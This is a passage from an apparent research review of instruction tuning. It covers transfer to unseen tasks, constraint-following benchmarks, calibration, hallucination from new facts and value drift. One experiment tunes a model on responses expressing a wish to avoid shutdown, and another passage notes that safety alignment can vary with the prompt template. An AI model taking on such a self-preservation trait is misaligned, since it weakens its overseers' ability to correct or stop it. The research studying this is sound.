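| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |

In the first two rows, tuning on other tasks worked about as well as putting examples of the task in the base model's prompt. The base model had evidently already learned the French and the trivia, and either method got it to use them. Tuning worked better than examples on the next two tasks and worse on Romanian.

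Varying the tasks mattered more than varying the wording. Tuning on up to four datasets per task cluster instead of one raised the average score on three held-out clusters by almost 10%, while using ten templates per dataset instead of one made little or no difference.

When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions and trained on only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, the average score on four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. In response tuning, however, models learned to follow requests without training on any. The results probably differ because bare inputs teach a model to guess the task from the kind of text it receives, which hurts performance when an instruction asks for something else. Response tuning leaves the user's turn empty, so it can't teach this habit.

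### Small models and larger collections

FLAN's instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

Later results don't fit that explanation. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned five sizes of T5, an older family of Google models, on up to 1,836 tasks. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% after tuning on the full collection and 41.4% after tuning on the 2021 FLAN data. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the held-out score by a similar amount, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. If 40 tasks could use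 up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,836 tasks should have far exceeded the capacity of one with 3 billion.

The two tests aren't equally strict, though. MMLU was a new dataset for these models, but their tuning data contained other question answering. T5 also has a different architecture from FLAN. But the 7-billion-parameter models that Hewitt and colleagues tuned on a single task also answered other kinds of requests, so instruction tuning can improve a small model on tasks it wasn't tuned on.

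Some parts of the tuning data helped only on unfamiliar tasks. The collection included reversed tasks, such as FLAN's requests to write a film review. Removing them left the 3-billion-parameter model's score on familiar tasks at 73.8 but lowered its MMLU score from 50.3% to 41.7%.

A model can do worse on tasks it was tuned on when the prompts use a format absent from the tuning data. Longpre and colleagues removed all training prompts that contained worked examples, then tested the model on tasks from the tuning data. Its score fell from 74.8 to 62.2 when the test prompts contained worked examples, but only from 73.8 to 72.5 when they did not.

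### Precise constraints

Requests often include rules about the form of the answer, such as a word limit. IFEval tests 25 kinds of rule that a short program can check, and by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. Some developers had generated training data from the benchmark's list of rules, so a high score could mean that a model had learned to follow those 25 kinds rather than rules in general.

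To find out, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench, which attaches 58 new kinds of rule to real users' requests. One asks for two statements for every question, and another for every *n*th word to be in French. Scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model separate instruction tuning from the later stages:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
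|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| All of Tülu's stages | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning on rules | 92.2 | 44.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between the columns as overfitting. Some of the gap must come from the difficulty of the rules, which they deliberately chose to be challenging. A model could fail to keep an exact ratio of statements to questions even after training on that rule. The DPO version scored 45.3 on IFBench's counting rules but only 7.0 on its rules about words, though both groups were new to it.

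One experiment separated novelty from difficulty by training models on IFEval's own rules with different numbers. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how instruction tuning transfers, but it shows that a model can learn a rule at some values and follow it less reliably at others.

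Training on rules can also make a model follow them so closely that it answers the request badly. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word. Many models write the recipe but break the rule, while models with the extra reinforcement learning tend to keep the rule but write a worse recipe. One such model answered a problem about a flower shop's profits by repeating the required keywords. The extra training also lowered Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3.

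A model can learn to obey new rules without instruction tuning. After reinforcement learning on rules, the Llama-3.1-8B base model scored 54.1 on IFBench, while Tülu's DPO version of the same model scored 44.6. The runs from base models allowed written-out reasoning and responses of up to 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048, which may explain the difference. A Qwen base model trained this way learned to obey rules but did not become a useful assistant. It scored 53.7 on IFBench but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on school mathematics.

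In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Developers have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, but researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) tests a preference-learning method on both IFEval and IFBench. IFBench's rules apply to a whole response, while *LIFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark with rules that cover only part of a response.

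### Languages

FLAN's translation scores are also evidence about how a model tuned mostly on English handles other languages. About 10% of the base model's pretraining data was in languages other than English. When Wei and colleagues left translation out of the tuning data, FLAN scored 36.8 BLEU from Romanian to English without examples in its prompt, close to the base model's 37.5 with them. From English to Romanian, it scored 16.7 without examples, against 22.9 for the base model with them. Wei and colleagues attribute the weakness in translating out of English to the mostly English pretraining data and a vocabulary of tokens built for English. But pretraining can't explain why the same base model did better with examples than FLAN did without them. FLAN itself reached 20.5 with examples, so part of the problem was getting the model to use the Romanian it had already learned.

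When asked to answer a question in Danish, FLAN translated the question into Danish instead of answering it. In another published example, it did answer in the requested language. Two examples are too few to support a general claim, and Wei and colleagues left cross-lingual experiments to future work.

Developers soon had less need to know whether tuning in English carries over to other languages, because they added more languages to the tuning data. Longpre and colleagues list four multilingual or bilingual collections from 2022 besides their own. Adding languages is sensible for a product, but researchers can't use a model tuned on Danish requests to find out whether English tuning carries over to Danish. To test this cleanly, they can tune a multilingual base model only in English, then try it in languages that appeared only in its pretraining data.

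### Boxed answers outside mathematics

A small experiment shows how much transfer can depend on seemingly incidental wording. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a model on 150 simple mathematics problems. Each solution ended with its answer in a box, made with a standard typesetting command. They wanted the model to box its final answers on every subject. Few users would want that, but it stands in for habits a developer might want everywhere, such as a customer-service assistant always naming its company.

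Each run used supervised tuning with LoRA updates, went through the examples ten times, and was repeated with three random seeds. The test had 350 prompts in seven areas outside mathematics, including gifts, food and technical help. In some versions of the training data, every response began with the same extra sentence.

| Training responses | Non-mathematics answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 10.3% |
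| Preceded by "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| Preceded by "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| Preceded by "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Preceded by other neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The 10.3% is a reasonable result of training on mathematics alone. The data is equally consistent with boxing every answer and with boxing only the answers to mathematics problems, and the second is the usual convention.

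The stated reason probably works in two steps. Training teaches the model to open its responses by saying it will box the answer, and the model then does so because text that announces a boxed answer usually goes on to give one. When de la Fuente and Conmy put the sentence at the start of an untrained model's response, that model also became more likely to box its answer. The third row fits this too, since those models boxed their answers without being trained to write the box. The sentence doesn't have to come first. With paraphrases of it spread over the first five sentences of the response, a newer Qwen model boxed 95.6% of non-mathematics answers.

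The neutral sentences are harder to explain, and de la Fuente and Conmy say they have no explanation for the 62.5%. They tentatively suggest that the sentence about "a larger set of problems" makes a prompt look like a problem with a formatted answer. That could explain why this sentence raised the rate more than the others did, but not why even the least effective one doubled it. A shared opening may be part of the cause. If the model learns to begin every response with the same sentence, a response about gifts begins like a training example, and whatever followed that sentence in training becomes more likely. One test would be to delete the sentence from the model's responses partway through and let the model continue.

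The starting model, Qwen3-4B, was already a chat model, so the result concerns further tuning rather than the first tuning of a base model. It may also have boxed many mathematics answers before the experiment, in which case the plain examples would have taught it little.

### Base and tuned models on unfamiliar tests

Instruction tuning could also make a model worse on unfamiliar tests. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The tests included GSM8K, which covers school mathematics, and MedCalc, which covers clinical calculations such as drug doses and risk scores. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem and got credit if any was right, a measure called pass@20.

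Without worked examples in the prompt, the base model won seven of the eight comparisons on GSM8K and six of eight on MedCalc. Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models do better when the test changes and that tuned models rely on examples. Three of the GSM8K pairs show both the pattern and a problem with it:

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
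|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Tuned Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scores lower on school mathematics than a tuned model with 0.6 billion. Eight examples raise its score to 95.8%, so most of the loss probably comes from the format of its answers or how the scoring program read them, rather than from weaker reasoning.

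Munjal and colleagues also generated the 20 attempts very differently for base and tuned models. For base models, they started each attempt with a different first token and then always took the most likely next token. For tuned models, they drew 20 random samples at a temperature of 0.05. At that temperature, a 60/40 choice between two tokens becomes 99.97/0.03, so the samples will often be nearly identical.

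Pass@20 heavily favors varied responses. If each attempt by a base model independently has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 20 is right is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. A tuned model that gives the same response 20 times and is right on 60% of problems scores only 60%, although a user who asked once would be much better off with it. Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to test whether a base model with a stronger sampling method could match a tuned model, and they leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work. Their results can answer that question but can't show which model reasons better.

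Some of the medical results look like lucky guessing. In MedCalc's diagnosis category, the smallest base model got 93.3% and tuned Kimi-K2 got 68.3%, but the same base model got only 5.0% on dates. Clinical scores are often small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts are much more likely to include the right score by chance than the right date.

The scoring differed as well. The tuned models had to put their answers in JSON, while a small language model searched the base models' text for an answer. On MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark, changing only the grading program reduced the Qwen3-14B base model's lead over its tuned version from 10.8 points to 0.8.

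Worked examples in the prompt closed most of the gap between the tuned models and the base models on GSM8K, where each group then won four comparisons, but not on MedCalc. With one example, the base models won seven of eight MedCalc comparisons, and the base Llama-3-70B's lead over its tuned version grew from 6.8 points to 19.1.

The MedCalc tables may also contain errors. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM and Llama base models have identical scores in six of seven categories, and the two largest leads for base models depend on those rows. The Qwen3-0.6B base model with one example also has the same score in every category as the Qwen3-8B base model with no examples.

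Munjal and colleagues report another drop on the harder mathematics problems after they were altered so that memorised solutions would not work. Tuned Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3%. But the table for this test includes only tuned models, and the altered problems may be harder, so we can't conclude that tuning caused the drop. The tuned models in all these comparisons were released versions, and most had also gone through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

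### Without the chat template

Tuning data always comes in some format, usually a chat template, so a plain request without the format's markers is outside the tuning distribution. On many tasks, a tuned model still follows such a request instead of just continuing the text, and it sometimes does better than with the markers. This suggests that following requests on those tasks doesn't depend on the markers.

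*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compares accuracy on 200 mathematics questions with and without each model's chat template. Every prompt included one worked example. The template lowered accuracy for all six models, usually by a lot. The worked example probably helps to replace the template's markers, since it already shows that an answer follows each question. The result is evidence about tuning only for the chat versions among the six, because a base model wouldn't be expected to do well with markers it never trained on.

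Another model's template can also work. In *CaLLM* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 averaged 0.21 on one group of eight tasks with its own template and 0.31 with Alpaca's, which marks the request and response with plain headings. Gemma's own template fell furthest behind on tasks that need a fixed form of output, such as completing code. On a second group of 19 tasks, the averages were almost equal, but the model did well on different tasks with each template. The choice of template therefore affected the form of the answers at least as much as whether the model attempted the task.

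*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) tested how well seven tuned models could find a fact in a long text, with and without a chat template. When the first words of the response were supplied, the models found the fact in 96% to 100% of cases without the template. All seven did worse with it, though most lost only a few points. The worst-affected model fell from 99.3% to 84.7%, and to 72.0% when it also had to write the first words itself. These models could evidently read and use the request without the template's markers.

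The chat template's markers seem to matter more for the manner of a response. Yun and colleagues found that removing them makes responses more varied. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares base and tuned models with and without the template and finds that the template switches the voice in which a model refers to itself. Adding a direction to the model's internal state had the same effect. A tuned model can therefore have the assistant's voice in its weights but use it mainly when the template is present.

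The effects of the markers and the request on safety behaviour are harder to separate. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studies models that became less safe after training on another model's responses. The experiment removed the template's special tokens, then the labels for user and assistant, and finally all formatting around a harmful request. The size of the safety loss changed with the format, but no single part of the template accounted for it. Removing the labels had different effects on different models. A safety test that uses only the official template therefore may not show how the same weights respond when a developer formats requests differently.

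## Facts, confidence and other abilities after tuning

A tuned model can follow an unfamiliar request and still answer it falsely, and its tuning data may be partly responsible. Suppose an example asks where Benedict is located, and the response is "Hubbard County". The example doesn't show whether the base model learned this fact in pretraining or only the writer knew it. If the model learned it, the example strengthens an existing link. If it didn't, training on the example changes the model more, because the right answer starts with a very low probability. The model can lower the loss by memorising this one answer, or by giving more probability to American counties in general after questions of this kind. In the second case, it learns to name a plausible place without knowing the right one.

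### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. (A hallucination is a plausible but false answer.) They took questions about people, places and works from an existing dataset and asked the base model each one using ten prompts, each with four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then used these answers to sort the facts into four groups.

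| Group | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten prompts | (not needed) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | (not needed) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

"Unknown" therefore means that the model gave 170 wrong answers, which isn't quite the same as lacking the fact. If each sample had a 1% chance of being right, all 160 samples would still be wrong about a fifth of the time.

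Gekhman and colleagues then tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did no harm, and removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and its accuracy on new questions was lower the more unknown facts the set contained. A straight line fitted the results well:

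accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

If half of the set is unknown, this gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

Some of the loss was in facts the model had answered reliably before tuning. A model tuned only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best point and 55.8% after 50 passes. For a model tuned on maybe-known facts, the figures were 98.4% and 97.5%. Tuning on maybe-known facts also gave better overall accuracy than tuning on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5%), mostly because the model improved on other facts it had answered inconsistently.

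Fifty passes through short trivia answers is very different from ordinary instruction tuning, which often makes only a few passes through longer and more varied responses. The experiment shows that the damage can happen and that stopping early avoids most of it.

### What a model says when it doesn't know

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what models guess when a question is unfamiliar. They proposed that a model lowers its loss on unfamiliar finetuning examples by learning the best single guess for all of them, and then gives that guess when a new question is also unfamiliar.

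In one experiment, researchers tuned Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version of the data, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C. A model that can't answer these questions has a loss of 1.39 if it spreads its probability evenly over all four letters and 0.69 if it splits it evenly between B and C, so training favours the split. On new questions, the tuned model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. When the training answers were spread over all four letters, the model's guesses were also spread over all four.

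The same mechanism can teach a model to admit ignorance. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the tuned model gave that response more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" responses to random questions, the model gave that response about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. So the training data has to pair the response with questions that the particular model can't answer, and a dataset written for one model may be wrong for another.

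Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options would score −1.75 on average. The model guessed when declining to answer also scored −3, but declined when doing so scored 0. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that this rewards confident guesses.

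### Damaged facts or a habit of answering

The losses that Gekhman and colleagues found were on questions the base model could answer, unlike the questions Kang and colleagues studied. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of those losses in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the result with newer models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training data reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the unknown facts were left out.

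They considered three explanations. The model might acquire a general tendency to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, it might run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might disturb old ones that the network represents in a similar way. To distinguish between these, they invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two further sets mixed the two styles. The table gives the results for 10,000 invented facts of each kind, with similarity measured between the model's internal states before tuning.

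| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million invented facts, the loss was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for random labels. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so limited capacity can't be the main cause. The pattern also fits Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which the effect of one example on another text depends on how similarly the model processes the two.

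Kaplan and colleagues think their results also count against a habit of answering, because every version of the data rewarded answering equally often. That is less certain, since a habit learned on names like "Bergadena" might carry over to Milan, while one learned on random labels might apply only to random labels. They also tested the model on questions it had answered correctly before, so their results can't show whether it had become readier to guess. One could test this by asking each tuned model about invented places absent from its training data and allowing "I don't know" as an answer. If tuning only damaged stored facts, the model should make up answers to these questions no more often than before.

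Two repairs worked well. One trains only the attention parts of the network, which move information between positions in the text. The model learned only 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the well-known ones, compared with 78.0% after ordinary tuning. The other repair lets the model learn new facts but penalises divergence from a copy saved after one pass through known facts. This cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2. A similar penalty used by Shi and colleagues had stopped a model from learning to answer at all, probably because it measured divergence from the base model, which, unlike the saved copy, had not learned the question-and-answer format.

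The damage was much smaller on real instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Its accuracy on a set of facts was 82.0% before tuning. It fell to 79.5% after ordinary tuning, but rose to 85.2% with the divergence penalty and 86.0% with attention-only training. They emphasise a fall of 7.4 points, but they measure it from the highest accuracy that any of the runs reached during tuning.

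Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that a fact a model no longer states may still be in its weights. A short round of training on unrelated known facts would help show whether it is. If the model then gave the missing answers, even though that training did not include them, the earlier tuning had made them harder to retrieve but had not erased them.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions. It has 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 45 are right (75%), and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are right (60%). The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

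ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

A low error doesn't make a model useful. One that predicts coin tosses with 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model is 70% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss (from 0.696 to 0.673 when there are only two possible answers). Pretraining should find such easy improvements, provided that the model can tell from the question how its own answers are likely to be distributed. Instruction tuning uses the same loss, so the argument also applies to it, at least until the model overfits. The argument doesn't apply to DPO or reinforcement learning, which have different objectives.

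To measure confidence, researchers sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was badly miscalibrated.

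*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration worsened at an earlier stage, supervised tuning. On trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had an ECE of 0.163 after supervised tuning, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning, and its base model was better calibrated than all three. The paper measures confidence as the average probability of all the tokens in a response, which may explain the disagreement. Suppose two models each give "Paris" a probability of 0.5 at the end of a four-token answer. If one gives each of the first three tokens 0.6 and the other gives each 0.99, their measured confidence is 0.58 and 0.87, although they are equally unsure of the fact. Supervised tuning makes wording more predictable, so it could raise this measure without changing how sure the model is of its answer. Applying both measures to the same checkpoints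 would show whether this explains the disagreement.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, because the answer is one letter. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their released chat versions on MMLU. The average expected calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the chat versions without a chat template and 0.220 with one. The template accounts for about a sixth of the increase, and the changed weights account for the rest. Accuracy also rose slightly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the increase in calibration error to instruction tuning, but released chat models like these have typically also had preference training or reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much each stage contributed.

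Supervised tuning can also improve calibration if the data is suitable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training the chat model Qwen3-4B on seven tasks and on judging its own answers to them. Supervised tuning gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for reinforcement learning on the same data. But a single checkpoint is weak evidence for any general claim. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that a score for the quality of a model's confidence estimates could drop by as much as 0.290 between consecutive passes through the tuning data.

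### Repairs for overconfidence

The simplest repair changes only the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked chat models how confident they were in an answer placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn. Moving it to the user's turn reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked for confidence.

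Tan and colleagues instead gave the tuned model's response to its base model and used the base model's token probabilities as the confidence. For OLMo 2 on trivia, this cut the ECE from 0.212 to 0.027. To avoid running a second model, they trained a single linear map from the tuned model's final internal states to the base model's, which gave an ECE of 0.031. The information needed for calibration must largely survive tuning if such a simple map can recover it.

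Some of this gain may only reflect lower confidence overall. Rescaling the tuned model's probabilities with one number, fitted on questions with known answers, did about as well on the same trivia (0.029). Tan and colleagues also show that their method is more accurate than the original at every confidence threshold, but fewer answers pass a given threshold when a method assigns lower confidence. Comparing the two when they answer the same number of questions would be fairer.

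Reinforcement learning can reward calibration directly. One method, which *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses as a baseline, adds a penalty based on the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 if it always states 70% and 0.29 if it always states 99%, so it scores worse when it overstates its confidence.

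### Text the model would not have written

Tuning can also lower scores on tests unrelated to the tuning data, and it seems to matter which model wrote the responses. De la Fuente and Conmy call responses on-model if the model being tuned wrote them and off-model if another model did. They had GPT-4.1 write responses that showed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid shutdown. GPT-4.1 and the student, Qwen3.5-4B, each rewrote those responses to make the reasoning more explicit, and the researchers tuned the student on one set of rewrites or the other.

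Before tuning, the student scored 73% to 74% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Tuning on its own rewrites lowered this to 67% for the animal trait and 69% for the shutdown trait. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it to between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family, lowered it no more than the student's own did. The drop was larger when the text was less likely under the student model, and didn't depend simply on how capable the writer was.

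The rewrites started from the same responses but differed in content. GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly, so they may have changed the model more in every respect. The effect also varied by test. On-model and off-model rewrites showed no clear difference on a sample of MMLU questions, and both kinds lowered performance on mathematics problems.

A larger experiment used Qwen3-32B and 9,963 responses that Claude Opus wrote from the viewpoint of a philosophy of impermanence. Not all of the scores come from the same test session.

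| Tuning data | GPQA |
|---|---|
| None | about 70% |
| Claude's responses | 48.0% |
| Claude's responses, with the 5% of tokens least likely under Qwen left out of the loss | 63.3% |
| Claude's responses mixed with 2,956 of Qwen's own to ordinary requests | 68.7% |
| Claude's responses first, Qwen's own afterwards | 71.2% |

Mixing in the model's own responses from the start prevented nearly all of the loss and kept the trained behaviour, whereas adding them afterwards weakened that behaviour. The extra requests don't explain the benefit, because the score was 71.7% with Qwen's answers to the 2,956 requests but only 38.9% with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests. The third row suggests that a small number of very unlikely tokens cause much of the harm, as one would expect when the training loss has its largest gradient on low-probability tokens.

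The last row is also evidence about forgetting. Training on a few thousand ordinary requests can't have retaught the model graduate-level science, so its weights must still have contained most of what it needed.

Part of the loss came from questions the model didn't answer. After de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the weights on Claude's responses, the model scored 50.5% and gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% before. Raising the limit on response length didn't help. The model was also less accurate than the original on the questions it did answer, which only a comparison on the same questions could show. Dividing its score by the share of questions it answered gives 71% accuracy, which misleadingly suggests no loss because the questions it failed to finish were mostly hard ones.

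School mathematics gives a similar result. In *Know When You're Wrong*, tuning Qwen3-4B on a benchmark's own worked solutions lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while tuning it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. But in the tests by Wu and colleagues, the same direct tuning that lowered Qwen3-4B's average raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 54.8 to 56.0. All these models were chat models before the tuning, so the results apply to further tuning, and a base model's first round might go differently.

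### Predicting text and human choices

Tuning can also make a model worse at predicting text outside the responses, as Chatterjee and colleagues found for the requests in the training data. This can happen without forgetting if tuning narrows the model's probabilities toward the likeliest continuation. Suppose a text continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. A model that splits its probability 70/30 has an average loss of 0.61, and one that splits it 95/5 has a loss of 0.93, although both rank the two continuations correctly. A higher temperature would correct the second model, but not one that no longer ranked the likelier continuation first. Comparing base and tuned models on ordinary documents, each at its best temperature, would separate narrowing from forgetting.

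Base models predicted people's decisions in games better than their tuned versions did in a large comparison. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. Each model read the rules and the history so far, and the researchers compared its probabilities for "accept" and "reject" with the person's choice. After they removed pairs that gave unusable results, the base model's predictions correlated better with the choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The prompt format doesn't explain this, because base models still predicted better about five times as often as tuned models when both received plain text, or when both received the chat template.

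Tuned models predicted people's choices better when there were no earlier rounds to consider. They did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games, in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer bargaining games. Their predictions for single-round games were also closer to the game-theoretic solution. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions towards how people ought to behave, and away from the retaliation and bluffing that develop over many rounds. Most of the tuned models had preference training, which the researchers consider the likely source of the shift, so little of it can be attributed to instruction tuning.

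They also argue that general forgetting would have made the tuned models worse everywhere. That is right, but tuned models may have become worse specifically at learning from a long history in the prompt, which would fit the results equally well. To test this, one could show base and tuned models a series of film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then ask for the label of a new review. If tuned models followed the swapped labels as well as base models do, they could still learn from earlier text in the prompt, and the shift towards approved behaviour would be the better explanation.

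## Values and character beyond the tuning examples

Shapira and colleagues compared released models, so they could only infer which training stage had shifted the predictions towards approved behaviour. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained their own models and measured the opinions in the models' answers during training.

### Opinions that come with the data

They tuned four Llama-3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

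The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic.

Tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came within the first 9% of training. Tuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The three shares add up to one, so the opposing share must have fallen by about 0.16. The same base model's answers therefore shifted toward different stances depending on which general-purpose dataset it was tuned on.

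The datasets lean the same way. Among examples similar to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues classed 500 of the neutral ones and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the "neutrality" that models learn from WildChat is therefore GPT-3.5's habit of declining to answer rather than a moderate opinion.

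Because both datasets contain questions like those in the test, some of the shift may be ordinary learning from examples on the same topic. Removing those examples and tuning again would show how much of the shift comes from the rest of the data. Bhatia and colleagues also suggest that synthetic data such as Alpaca makes models too agreeable. But a model can agree with a user and still oppose the topic, as when it answers "yes" to a user who asks whether to stop immigration. Asking every question in both directions would separate agreement with the user from support for the topic.

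### How much preference training changes opinions

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the tuned models further with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need a reference copy of the model. They conclude that preference training on two standard datasets causes little or no change in values. Their figures for one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, are less clear:

| Method | Immigration, support | Immigration, neutral | Climate action, support | Climate action, neutral |
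|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.18 |
| DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

SimPO's effect on support for immigration is larger than the 0.15 shift from tuning on Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues count the Alpaca shift as evidence that supervised tuning sets a model's values, so it is inconsistent for them to call a larger shift at the next stage minimal. A weaker version of their claim holds, since none of these shifts is as large as the 0.38 from WildChat.

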